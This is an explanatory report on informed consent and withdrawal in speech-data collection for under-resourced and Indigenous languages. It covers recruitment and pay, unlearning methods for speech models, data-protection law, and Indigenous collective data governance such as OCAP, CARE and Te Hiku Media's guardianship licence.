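When Javed and colleagues listened to the recordings, they found several voices under one participant's number. They suspect that some people had to leave and a relative carried on in their place. The relative may never have heard the explanation or signed anything, and so may not have consented. The team then asked each participant to record a short video, and rejected the data if the voices did not match. Some women did not want to be filmed, so a female member of staff verified them on a live call instead.

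The project could add teach-back in much the same way. Before starting, each person could spend a minute on it with the coordinator, who already sits beside them and checks each answer. For 16,237 people, this would add about 271 hours of audio, less than 4% of what the central team already listens to.

### Pay, and who does the asking

The Kenyan and Nigerian pay rates are close. Kenyan speakers received $16 for each hour of speech that passed review. In Nigeria, Maltais and colleagues paid $15 for about 250 sentences. The 216 people who read Hausa, Igbo or Yorùbá recorded about 214 hours in total, so the rate was roughly $15 per recorded hour.

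An hour of accepted speech can take much longer than an hour to produce, however. Wanzare and colleagues found in pilot trials that an hour of raw audio contained about 350 read sentences, but an hour of accepted speech needed 800 to 1,000. If raw audio includes the pauses between sentences, a speaker worked two to three hours to earn the $16. Speakers also bore the risk that background noise would spoil a recording, and between 6% and 17% of unscripted recordings failed review, depending on the language.

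The Indian project paid half a day's local wage for a session of one to four hours. People contributed 27 minutes of speech on average, so an hour of recordings cost slightly more than a full day's wage. Speakers earned the same however much they said, which seems fairer than paying by the amount recorded.

How recruiters are paid also matters for consent. For Maasai and Somali, the Kenyan project paid coordinators 700 shillings, about $5, for each participant who completed the required hour. Coordinators lost that payment whenever someone refused or quit, which gave them a reason to shorten the explanation and talk people out of their doubts. The project paid its field mobilisers daily allowances and could have paid the coordinators by the day too.

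*Swivuriso* found its speakers through online campaigns, community outreach and universities, but several of the other projects recruited through people the speakers knew or respected. These recruiters were often community leaders in Kenya and included speech therapists in Ghana, while coordinators in Nigeria recruited mostly from their own universities, communities, families and close friends. This approach makes sense because many Kenyans were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, and Wanzare and colleagues found that trusted local recruiters were critical to building trust. But it is hard to refuse a therapist or a relative, and none of the papers reports how many people refused.

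### Community oversight in Australia and Bangladesh

The Aboriginal English project involved Indigenous people at more stages than the other projects did. Before the project had funding, the researchers asked Aboriginal scholars to form an advisory committee. The university's ethics board received letters of support from the committee and the national institute for Indigenous studies. The board reviewed the consent forms, and so did Google's privacy and legal teams.

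The team also limited the topics people would be asked to discuss. In earlier research, two of the academics had used yarning, an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation, and recorded accounts of dispossession, trauma and suicide. That collection remains closed. Hutchinson and colleagues expected the new collection to be open, and Google would use it, so an Indigenous-owned company designed prompts on general topics.

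After recording, Indigenous research assistants were to listen to everything and erase culturally unsafe material, including stories about specific people, before anyone else received the data. This would protect people who are mentioned in a recording but never consented to it, such as the brother-in-law whose debts Awa mentions. A speaker's own consent can't protect them, however well she understands it.

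The contract gave the community less. Its clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property commits the two parties only to work out together how far Australian protocols should apply. Google funded the project and chose its goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kept Indigenous people from having full control. Their paper describes plans, so it offers no evidence of how well the screening worked.

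Indigenous Australians have been known to answer yes to a non-Indigenous person's question even when they haven't fully understood it, a habit that linguists call gratuitous concurrence. This is one reason the researchers avoid direct questions when they collect speech. They don't apply the same caution to consent, although a consent form ends in a direct question and the paper describes no other way of asking it. The Malian adults in the vaccine trials may have shown the same politeness. Robinson's question about who may see the material would be safer, because nobody can answer it with a yes.

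In Bangladesh, the project held meetings in eight regions before it recorded anyone, and later presented each finished dataset to community members for review and acceptance. None of the other papers describes this second step. Rashid reports that the team corrected errors and culturally inappropriate content, but does not say whether any community could have stopped publication or tried to.

The corpus includes a field for the speaker's name. Rengmitcha has about six remaining speakers, all over 60, so leaving out their names would have done little to hide who they were. Being honest with such a small group means telling speakers that people will know who they are.

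### What people who stutter asked for

Most of these projects decided how to handle the data and then asked people to agree. In *Govern With, Not For* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues instead started by studying what people who stutter in China and the United States want from anyone who uses their speech to build AI.

The researchers first interviewed eight advocates and specialists, six of whom stutter, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked who should have access to recordings, whether companies could use them and on what terms, and who should own and oversee the dataset. The answers shaped an online survey, which 83 people in China and 66 in the United States completed. The researchers consulted community organisations to set the payment of $10 or 20 yuan for 10 to 15 minutes.

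Respondents in both countries favoured uses that would help people who stutter, such as better speech recognition, clinical support and public advocacy, over commercial or opaque ones. They thought consenting once was not enough and wanted the project to keep telling them, without being asked, how it was using their speech. They also wanted strong security and continuing control. Preferences were similar in the two countries, although Li and colleagues had expected them to differ more because the stigma around stuttering is much stronger in China. Li and colleagues add that small organisations would struggle to provide the updates, security and control that respondents wanted.

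The respondents came through advocacy and support groups and could fill in an online form, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most speakers. The survey also recorded what people wanted, not what they would understand during a recording session. Their wishes are still directly relevant to the Akan corpus, which contains over 19 hours of speech from people who stammer. Its consent form promised a right to withdraw at any time, but Wiafe and colleagues describe no plan to tell speakers who has used their recordings.

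Most speech projects could afford a similar study. Participant payments in the original study totaled roughly $1,300. In a village like Awa's, the researchers would first have to explain what the recordings were for, then ask the questions aloud.

### Guidance written for people who read

Published advice to collectors of speech data starts with a written consent form. CLEAR Global's *Glossary of key terms*, part of its playbook on collecting voice data, defines a consent form as one that contributors see before recording and sign if they agree. Such a form suits the organisation's own online volunteers but is little help to a facilitator recording people who cannot read.

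Another part of the glossary, on storing data for different uses separately, would help Awa more. A project would have to do this if she let it use her data for its own model but not publish the data. The playbook lets contributors ask for deletion at any time, but of the seven papers only the Ghanaian one offers a right to withdraw. Rashid leaves withdrawal to later phases of the project, although the complete dataset is already public.

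Of the people who asked for consent in these projects, the IndicVoices coordinators are most like the paid local intermediaries that Kaur and colleagues recommend for India.

The weakest part of current practice is matching the licence to what speakers were told. The South African team asks users not to clone voices, and the Kenyan team forbids surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. Both released their data under CC BY 4.0, but *Swivuriso* itself notes that this licence does not allow additional legal restrictions. It also discusses newer licences that African researchers designed to give communities more control. A speaker who is told that the project does not allow voice cloning may think this is guaranteed, when it is only a request. In Nigeria, people consented to the use of their recordings in "speech translation research", but Maltais and colleagues have made the dataset open.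 They intend to prohibit attempts to identify speakers, which would still allow many uses other than translation.

### What a dataset paper cannot show

Researchers could honestly write "all participants gave informed consent" after either a two-minute recital or an hour of conversation. Wiafe and colleagues give more detail than most by printing a screenshot of their consent page. The screenshot doesn't show what a therapist said to a participant who couldn't read the page, or whether he felt able to say no to her. Even a full transcript wouldn't establish that participants understood, since the Malian parents in Krosin's study had heard every point at least twice and some still misunderstood.

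The papers also do not show that any of these teams were careless. Conference papers are short, and reviewers of a speech dataset mostly want to know about hours, speakers and error rates. The ethics committees may hold unpublished scripts and forms, so it would be unfair to rank the projects by how much they wrote about consent.

Still, a team could easily supply the missing facts: the recorded explanation in each language, who gave it and how that person was paid, what people said when asked to explain it back, and how many refused or withdrew. Wanzare and colleagues mention more than 12,000 active users of their app but 4,677 contributors. Some of the others were reviewers or transcribers, and some may have read the terms and decided not to contribute. Wanzare and colleagues break down the reasons for rejecting recordings, including one category that accounts for 0.04% of them, but don't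 report how many people declined to take part.

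## What control remains once data is released or a model is trained?

The consent form for the Akan recordings promised speakers they could withdraw at any time. A project can fully honour such a promise only while it holds every copy of the recordings and has not trained a model on them. After that, it can honour a withdrawal only in part.

### Before release

Before release, a project can honour a withdrawal by simply deleting the speaker's files, but it has to know which ones are hers, and many projects cut the link between names and recordings to protect privacy. Wanzare and colleagues gave the Kenyan recordings ID numbers to separate them from names and phone numbers. *Saar-Voice* (2026), a corpus of the German dialect of Saarbrücken, kept no identifying details and filed everything under random IDs, yet told speakers that they could withdraw at any time. A speaker who hasn't kept her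 ID may be unable to show which recordings are hers.

Mozilla, which runs Common Voice, a large collection of speech from volunteers, says it may not be able to honour every request to delete recordings. An undated Mozilla help page asks people who want their recordings deleted to get in touch before they delete their profile, because afterwards nobody can match the recordings to the profile. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) gives participants even less control, because the team will review each request and decide what to remove while keeping the dataset coherent.

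The project could keep a locked list of names and IDs with Awa's recorded consent, which already links her name to her voice. She might also find her clips by speaking into Fanta's phone, if the project compared her voice with its recordings. Kyutai, a French non-profit AI laboratory, makes a similar comparison when it asks voice donors to say a few random sentences and checks the voice against the recording they submit. Somebody should listen to the matches, since sisters can sound alike.

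### After release

Creative Commons licences such as CC BY 4.0 are irrevocable, so even if the project stops offering the files, people who already have them may keep sharing copies. The licence covers copyright, not the speaker's privacy rights, so in Europe she could still ask a company to delete her voice under data protection law, if she knew which company to ask.

Kyutai's two documents for voice donors differ on what happens after a withdrawal. The terms of use from Kyutai (2025) give the laboratory a perpetual licence and allow it to publish the voice under CC0, which lets anyone use it without giving credit. If a donor withdraws, the laboratory will try to remove the voice from its internal databases and future releases. The privacy policy goes further by also covering datasets already published and requiring users to check for updates and drop the voices of people who have withdrawn.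 According to the policy, the laboratory can't guarantee that users will do so. The laboratory also warns donors there that somebody may copy their voice and make it say things they never said, which is franker than anything in the seven dataset papers.

Some deletion requests are honoured beyond the original dataset. Mozilla asks for an email address before anyone can download Common Voice, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a registry of open technology, notes that the project keeps a list of downloaders to support the right to be forgotten. In *MCV_train_list_update* on Hugging Face, a developer called m-wosik deleted clips from another dataset after Common Voice had removed them at speakers' request. But the hosting site DagsHub has a copy of Common Voice listed under the Mozilla Public License, a software licence, although Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0. The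 uploader probably copied the licence of Common Voice's code repository. Anyone who downloads the DagsHub copy is presumably missing from Mozilla's list.

Suppose Awa is one of 5,000 people who each recorded 36 minutes for a larger corpus, 3,000 hours in total. The project publishes one version in January and another in July under an open licence, and trains its own speech recogniser on the July version. Awa withdraws in September. By then, 400 people have given an email address to download the files, and an unknown number have got them elsewhere.

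| Where her voice is | What the project can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Its own storage | Delete her 36 minutes | Nothing, once it has cleared the backups |
| The January and July versions online | Replace both with versions that leave her out | Nothing for new downloaders |
| 400 logged downloads | Write to all of them | About 40 copies, if 90% comply |
| Copies nobody logged | Ask the hosting sites it knows about | Unknown |
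| Its own recogniser | Train the next one without her | The old one, on every phone where people installed it |
| Other people's models | Ask | Unknown |

Fewer downloads would not help much. If only 20 people had the files and each had a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The project can truthfully say that it will ask everyone it knows has her recordings to delete them, but it should almost never say that every copy will be deleted. Removing her recordings from the corpus would lose the project very little, since they make up only 0.02% of it.

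Controlled access would improve her chances. *PROCESS-2* (2026), a speech corpus for detecting early cognitive impairment, is also on Hugging Face, but applicants have to state their affiliation and purpose and sign an agreement not to pass the recordings on, because its creators judged voices too identifiable for open release. *BabelFake* (2026), a set of manipulated videos for testing deepfake detectors, will also require a check of each applicant's institution. A project that works this way knows who has the files unless a recipient breaks the agreement. It also turns away some useful people. One of the first open Bambara speech recognisers came from a developer known only by a username, who might have failed such a check.

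### After training

The surest way to remove Awa from a model is to train a new one on the other 4,999 speakers. A project that already plans to train a better recogniser for its next release can leave her out then without an extra training run. Retraining after every withdrawal would be expensive. To spend less, a project could split the speakers into ten groups of 500, train a model on each group, and combine the models' answers. When Awa leaves, the project retrains only her group's model. But each model learns from 300 hours of speech instead of 3,000, so the results will probably be worse.

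Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a model that has already learned from them. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, distinguish exact unlearning, which gives the same range of results as training afresh without the examples, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model and accepts some difference. A number called ε (epsilon) limits that difference for methods with a formal guarantee. Take any test that somebody could run on the model, and let *p* be the probability of a certain result after unlearning and *q* the probability after retraining from scratch. Leaving aside a small extra allowance, the guarantee is that

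*p* ≤ e^ε × *q* and *q* ≤ e^ε × *p*

The two probabilities differ by at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, but if ε is 50, one may be 5 × 10²¹ times the other, so the bound gives no meaningful guarantee.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues checked such guarantees by repeatedly training models on data that included a random half of some candidate examples, applying an unlearning method to remove that half, and having a program guess which examples had been in the training data. If unlearning works, the program should do little better than chance. Two methods with formal guarantees passed, including rewind-to-delete, which goes back to an earlier saved version of the model and continues training without the removed data. The common shortcuts did badly, with ε often at least 50 or 60. The tests used images and Shakespeare's text. The program knew more about the training than an outsider normally would, so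 the shortcuts may leak less in practice. Passing shows only that this audit found no fault.

The best evidence on speech recognition comes from Ok, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*. They trained a recogniser on 100 English speakers, used various methods to remove five of them, and compared the results with a model trained without those five. They then ran an attack that attempted to infer from the model's internal workings whether a speaker had been in the training data. The attack used recordings that were not in the training data, so it was detecting traces of the voice itself rather than of particular clips.

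| Model | Words wrong for the five speakers | Attacker's score on the five (50 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 60.1 |
| Trained without them | 11.1% | 52.7 |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 9.6% | 52.6 |
| Gradient ascent, a common shortcut | 99.6% | 64.4 |

Their method came very close to matching a model trained without the five speakers. But the attacker was simple, and the method has no formal guarantee, like the methods that did badly in the audit. The speakers whose data remained also became easier to detect, with a score of 74.8, up from 70.4 in the original model. The unlearning made 25 passes through the data, the same number the paper reports for every model, so it is unclear what the method saves over retraining.

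Gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse on the unwanted clips, left a recogniser that could hardly understand the five speakers but still showed signs of having been trained on their speech. Some researchers want a model to lose its ability to understand a speaker. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) tries to make a version of OpenAI's Whisper forget one speaker, and counts a higher error rate for that person as success. Its stated reason is that people may not want a machine to transcribe them. This would penalise Awa for leaving, because the app would stop understanding her.

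Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* that most unlearning methods also use the rest of the training data, which a developer may have deleted or may not be allowed to share. Their method needs only the recordings being removed, but they again measure forgetting by how badly the model does on those recordings. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) proposes building models that keep what they learn about individual examples in a separate memory, where a developer can delete it immediately. The paper supports this with tests but gives no formal guarantee.

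Synthetic voices need a different safeguard. The method in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) makes a speech generator unable to copy chosen speakers, though it then copies everyone else 2.6% less well. But these generators can also imitate people they never trained on. The method in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) therefore leaves the trained model unchanged and blocks chosen voices when it produces speech, which works for those people too. The block presumably requires a sample of the voice, and anyone running their own copy of a model can leave the block out. So removing Awa from a model's training data would do little to prevent imitation. Keeping her recording away from people who might misuse it would help, but an open release gives them access to it.

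A speaker couldn't check any of this herself. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues requires running the developer's training process many times. In simpler checks, someone plants marked examples in the data and looks for them later, but the paper cites evidence that a dishonest company can evade these checks. She would have to rely on the company's word or on an independent auditor with access to its systems.

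### What the law requires

Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, but this doesn't make what the organisation did with her data beforehand unlawful. She can then have the data erased, unless the organisation has another legal basis for keeping it. If the organisation has published the data, it must take reasonable steps to tell others who hold the data that she wants it erased. This is a reason for organisations to log downloads and write to recipients.

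Ok and colleagues write that such laws let people have their data removed from trained systems. That goes further than the text of the GDPR, which doesn't say whether a trained model counts as personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data, so a request for erasure doesn't apply to the model. That December the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, said that whether a model contains personal data depends on whether somebody could extract it. The board added that regulators may order a company to delete a model trained unlawfully.

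In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission used this sanction against Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled its users, requiring it to delete models it had built from their pictures. The Kenyan court in the Worldcoin case ordered the companies to destroy the iris data, which is different from destroying any models trained on it. A speaker can therefore usually get her file deleted, but deleting a model is mostly a penalty for breaking the law. If Awa's consent was valid when the project trained its model, she probably can't make the project delete it just because she later changed her mind.

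### What voice actors did not foresee

Even professional voice actors, who have contracts and sometimes agents, lose track of their recordings. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 of them in the United States. One had recorded the original male voice of a technology company's assistant, under a contract covering any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". The company later licensed the voice to other firms, and the actor learned from a daughter and a friend that it had turned up in commercials, explainer videos and a video game.

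Others described uses that nobody could have predicted from the job. Players used a game character's voice in AI-generated pornographic scenes, which the actor heard about from fans. Another actor came across a political commercial in a voice that sounded like her own, though she had never recorded it. Written limits often failed too. One actor's "No-AI" clause never reached the game's developers, who synthesised the voice, and another actor found permission to replicate the voice in an appendix that only the publisher had signed.

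These are the actors' own accounts, and at least one of the incidents Sharma and colleagues list is hypothetical. Twenty interviews can't show how common misuse is, but they are more informative about how people discover it, which was mostly by luck. One actor said there is no way to check that a client keeps to the agreement "unless I catch it in the wild".

Awa has fewer chances to find out that her voice has been used. Her sister might recognise a clone of it on Malian radio, but nobody in the village would hear an English advertisement in Berlin. A speech recogniser trained on her recordings would not reproduce her voice, so nobody could recognise her from it.

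The project would have to look for uses of the corpus on Awa's behalf. Two or three times a year, somebody could search for models and datasets that name the corpus as a source, check the download list, and announce the findings on Bambara radio. Fanta could pass on anything people had heard. These checks would mostly find honest users, since fraudsters won't cite the corpus. But the people who stutter in Li and colleagues' survey wanted unprompted updates like these, and the project could also complain to a hosting site or regulator for Awa. Few of the actors had a lawyer or union to do that for them.

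### Material for which nobody was asked

Some training data come from people who were never asked to consent to AI training, so they have no consent to withdraw. *AI Reflections*, a University of British Columbia teaching resource, describes how researchers, governments and churches collected material from Indigenous peoples without consent. Publishers printed it, libraries digitised it, and software that gathers web pages for AI training can now copy whatever is openly accessible. Other speakers agreed to a different use. LibriSpeech, a standard speech recognition dataset, comes from volunteers who read books aloud for a free audiobook library, and the people in the Malian radio archives were talking to listeners.

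Leaving such material out is the right choice for recordings of ceremonies, children or family secrets, and for collections that their custodians have closed, such as the Australian yarning recordings. But for a language as close to extinction as Rengmitcha, old tapes may hold much of the speech that will ever be recorded, and leaving them out could deprive the speakers' grandchildren of a tool they would have wanted.

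The developer could seek permission instead. Some speakers will still be alive, and a radio station could ask on air for anyone in its archive to come forward, which would at least give them a chance to object. If a speaker has died, a descendant may know what she would have minded, though relatives can disagree. An archive or university usually controls the tapes, so the developer needs its permission too. That permission isn't enough without evidence of what the speaker was told, because an institution can own a tape without knowing what she would have accepted.

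The third option is to use the material under restrictions. *CANDOR* (2026) brings together 31 older collections of dysarthric speech (speech affected by poor muscle control). Its creators hold individual consent records for only a few of the collections, and 19 of the 31 forbid redistribution. They plan to publish their code and a register of the collections, but researchers must ask the custodians for the restricted recordings. This keeps whatever limits the original collectors agreed to, although it can't show that the speakers understood them.

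For broadcast speech, a developer could reasonably train a speech recogniser after an appeal on air and an independent review, as long as it does not publish the audio or build synthetic voices. Those steps are not enough for a field tape of a woman talking about her family, which a developer should leave out until someone with a real connection to her has agreed. Scraped web pages are the hardest case, because the archive's conditions are usually no longer attached once a page is in a dataset. The developer can at least check which archives are among the sources and remove those whose custodians never allowed copying.

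### Promises a project can keep

A facilitator could replace "you can withdraw at any time" with narrower promises that are true, each of which would commit the project to some work.

| What the facilitator could say | What the project must do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "You can withdraw at any time" | Recall every copy and retrain every model | As soon as one stranger has the file |
| "Until the first rains, we can delete everything" | Keep a list of whose recordings are whose, train on nothing, and come back to ask | The project trains early to speed up transcription |
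| "After that, we will take you out of our files and ask others to do the same" | Log downloads and write to everybody on the list | Unlogged copies, and people who ignore the request |
| "The next machine we build won't learn from you" | Retrain from the remaining recordings for each new version | The money runs out and there is no next version |
| "Only people who sign an agreement will get your recording" | Check applicants, forbid copying, and pay somebody to run this for years | A recipient breaks the agreement |

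A project can make the second, third and fourth promises together and still license its corpus openly. The fifth also protects Awa against imitation, but a project that makes it cannot release its corpus openly. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* describes how Mozilla keeps Common Voice under CC0 and now offers a separate platform to communities that want other terms.

Whichever promise the facilitator makes, he should add that Awa can leave without giving a reason or asking permission, since most parents in the Malian malaria study believed they needed the scientists' agreement. He should also tell her what happens if the laboratory closes. If he promises that she can still get an answer in ten years, an institution that will exist then, such as a university or a national archive, must be ready to take over the list of names and the duty to act on it.

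## How do Indigenous peoples govern data collectively?

A promise to a speaker about her recordings protects her only while someone she can reach still holds them and is accountable for them. Many Indigenous peoples have concluded they should hold their own data, or at least set the terms for whoever does. They claim this as a right of the whole people, in addition to whatever each speaker has agreed to.

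### From self-determination to data

Indigenous peoples' claim to govern data collectively starts from self-determination, a people's right to govern itself and pursue its own development. The UN General Assembly recognised this right in its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 31 adds a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, including oral traditions. This seems to imply that a people should also control recordings of its oral traditions and have a say in what others build from those recordings.

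The Declaration also sets free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as the standard for outsiders' decisions that affect a people, such as a new law or a mine on its land. "Free" means without threats or manipulation, "prior" means before the decision is made, and "informed" means much the same as it does in a clinic. The people as a whole, rather than each individual, gives or refuses FPIC through its own representative institutions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration, partly because they feared that FPIC would amount to a veto. All four have since endorsed it, but the argument about the veto continues, because Article 19 obliges states only to consult "in order to obtain" consent.

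The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples does not explicitly mention datasets. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the Human Rights Council, finds a right to data implied in thirteen of the Declaration's articles. It defines Indigenous data as information in any format that is "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples", including their languages. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to own, control, access and possess data that come from them.

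The phrase "may affect" is broad. The study reports that supermarket face recognition in New Zealand has misidentified Māori people, so the cameras' data might be covered, though a supermarket couldn't ask a tribal assembly to approve every software update. The experts accept that the same rights can't apply in the same way to every kind of data. Recordings of an Indigenous language are an easier case, because they come from the people and carry their culture.

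The study distinguishes sovereignty, which only a people can exercise, from governance, meaning rules that a government or company can also adopt. Google could follow Indigenous rules on screening and storage, as it planned to in the Aboriginal English project, and still make the final decision about what the recordings were used for.

The experts want sovereignty to cover trained AI models as well as the data, which goes further than the text of the GDPR. They also ask companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) and to invest in AI that Indigenous people lead. One of their examples shows that a database can do harm without a leak. When India digitised its land records, the system did not account for land that communities own together, and Adivasi (Indigenous) communities lost land as a result.

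The study also suggests filming consultations, if both sides agree, so that people can later check whether everyone kept to the agreement. Filming would suit an unwritten language.

In an opinion piece that the United Nations (2026) published in September, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park argue that consent should continue through the whole life of an AI system, including its evaluation and revision, and that some knowledge should not be digitised at all. A people that holds its own recordings could insist on continuing consent, because developers would have to ask again for each new version. If a people's speech is already in an open corpus, developers could reuse it without asking.

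### Five instruments

Several Indigenous peoples and their allies have turned the general right into more specific rules. The table shows who decides under each instrument and what happens if somebody ignores it.

| Instrument | Who decides about the data | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP (Canada, 1998) | Each First Nation | No penalty in the principles themselves, though a contract or a research funder may impose one |
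| CARE (2019) | The people concerned, through its own institutions | No penalty |
| San Code of Research Ethics (South Africa, 2017) | The South African San Council | The San can refuse to work with the institution again |
| Local Contexts labels (since 2010) | The community writes the label, and an archive or museum displays it | No penalty |
| IEEE 2890-2025 | Nobody, since it only describes how to record where data came from | No penalty, unless a contract or funder requires the standard |

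First Nations in Canada drew up the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) while they were taking charge of a national survey of their health. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns her personal information. Control covers every stage of research, and access means that people can see data about themselves no matter who holds it. Possession means physically holding the data. It matters most in practice because the Canadian government may have to release records it holds if a member of the public asks, even if the First Nation objects, but it can't release records it doesn't hold. First Nations organisations still run the health survey, so the principles have produced at least one large dataset under First Nations control.

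The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, released them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, which guide scientists in making data easy to find and reuse. Unlike FAIR, the CARE principles cover who gains from the reuse, but they are so general that a project team could say it followed all four without changing much. The Expert Mechanism treats CARE as a baseline where a people has no rules of its own yet. In 2024, the Saami Council adopted more specific principles, based on CARE, to give Sámi institutions control over data that the Sámi have helped to produce.

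The San Code came out of a dispute over consent. In 2010 geneticists published DNA sequences from four San men in Namibia who could not read. San leaders objected that the paper contained private and demeaning details, and asked how the men had consented. The researchers replied that they had filmed each man's consent and that ethics committees in three countries had approved the work, but they would not tell the leaders more. The committees accepted the filmed consent, but it didn't answer the leaders' question about what the men had understood.

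Under the Code, researchers take a proposal to the San Council before they approach anyone, and return for approval before they publish. They have to avoid academic language, and they may not assume that the San can't understand complicated ideas. The Code also raises the possibility of publicly listing offenders in extreme cases. These rules give the San some power over a geneticist who needs new blood samples, but much less over an AI developer, who may need only recordings that somebody else made years ago.

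The scholars Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded Local Contexts, which gives communities digital labels to adapt and attach to material in other people's collections. In 1890 an anthropologist recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders, making some of the world's earliest field recordings. The US Library of Congress now shows the tribe's labels beside the digital copies. One of them, in Passamaquoddy, means "This is not sold". The tribe did not need to own the cylinders to label them, so labels are useful where a museum or library won't return its holdings.

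IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, has approved a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning where the data came from and who has an interest in them. Its makers describe it in the Indigenous Data Alliance's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* (2026). An Indigenous Caucus helped draft the text, which is free to read. IEEE's recommended practices are guidance, whereas its full standards set requirements that people must meet to comply.

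Provenance records could still help where others have built on a dataset, as with RobotsMali's griot recordings. If every copy of the files included the record, later developers would at least know whom to ask about the recorded voices.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, has gone furthest in putting collective control of speech data into practice. Five iwi (tribes) own the station together. It describes its history in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, published under its full name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika. Staff had been recording elders and community events for over two decades when, in May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that began the station's move into digital work. They wanted to pass on the Māori spoken in their region. Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive, got permission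 from the local iwi to digitise the archive.

The archive had to be online because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the region. Jones and his partner Keoni Mahelona built their own platform rather than use Facebook or YouTube, whose terms would have let the companies use the recordings.

Their speech recogniser began as a way to save labour, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). In 2016 Jones started interviewing native speakers in their nineties and wanted to show a transcript beside each interview, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. Many learners could read Māori aloud, so Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most sentences. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed, and in ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours.

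Only one group could win the prize, so nearly everyone recorded without being paid. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who recorded 4,000 phrases, said Te Hiku had told people that it would be the guardian of their recordings and they would still own them. An outside company could not easily earn such trust in ten days. But a team that wants a prize can pressure a reluctant member, and nobody seems to have tested what the speakers understood about training. The method also required reading, so it would not have worked in Awa's village.

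The first model got 86% of words right. By 2021, Te Hiku had a model with 92% accuracy, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*. The models trained on WAXAL did far worse, though the tests differ and Māori spelling is unusually regular.

### Why Te Hiku kept the recordings

Māori had given their data away in an earlier campaign, which the Māori Language Commission, Vodafone and Google ran during Māori Language Week in 2017. It gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app that would teach people to pronounce them. Google later told its partners that it couldn't deliver the app because its voice platform couldn't recognise Māori, Waatea News (2022) reports. Jones concluded that big technology companies are sometimes more interested in marketing than in the result.

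After Te Hiku launched its recording app, an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's staff regarded this as "indigenous data theft", according to ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. Their economic objection was that a company would charge Māori learners for a product made from Māori recordings. Jones told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the companies would "sell it back to us as a service".

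The history makes the objection stronger, because Māori would be paying foreign companies for lessons in a language that the state tried to stamp out among their ancestors. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some teachers beat pupils for speaking Māori. The share of Māori who spoke the language later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation.

Te Hiku doesn't deny that a company's Māori product might still be useful to learners. Jones and Mahelona expect to have to work with large companies one day if they want Māori voice assistants on ordinary phones. They wrote the licence so they could set the terms when that happens.

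### How the guardianship licence works

Te Hiku manages the recordings it holds by Māori customs and values under its Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence, and does not claim to own them. It has written several versions of the licence for different tools.

A learner who practises with Rongo, Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, keeps her recordings on her own phone unless she chooses to share them. If she does, Te Hiku Media becomes their guardian and may use them to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models, or for Māori-led research on pronunciation. This is broad consent in substance, but it is more acceptable than the usual kind because the guardian is a local organisation that holds the only copy and may belong to her own people. It is a separate problem to decide who may speak for a people. The licence can change, so she also has to trust those who will revise it.

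People remain guardians of the audio they upload to Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's transcription tool. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, they may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this rule, a company could use Kaituhi to transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio and train a competing model on the transcripts.

Outside organisations must ask Te Hiku for the recordings, and it gives access only to those that agree to respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass any benefit back to Māori people. The licence bans surveillance, discrimination and violations of human rights. The Kenyan *AfriVoices-KE* project put a similar ban on files it released openly, whereas Te Hiku makes organisations accept the ban before they get the recordings. Te Hiku has also let some of its own data scientists go because they "just want access to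 our data".

A newer project shows how a person and her people can both have a claim to the same voice. Researchers at the University of Waikato recorded a Māori language expert named Katipa reading thousands of sentences and built a synthetic voice that is hard to tell from her own. According to the university's account, *A voice for the future*, they tuned its pronunciation to sound right to Māori listeners. Te Taka Keegan, who leads the work, says in *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) that the voice is Katipa's under ordinary intellectual property law but belongs to the collective from a Māori perspective, because her ancestors handed it down. Google gave a grant without asking for a share. The team has not released the model, which also protects Katipa from imitation, and Keegan is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes.

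### African licences that ask for something back

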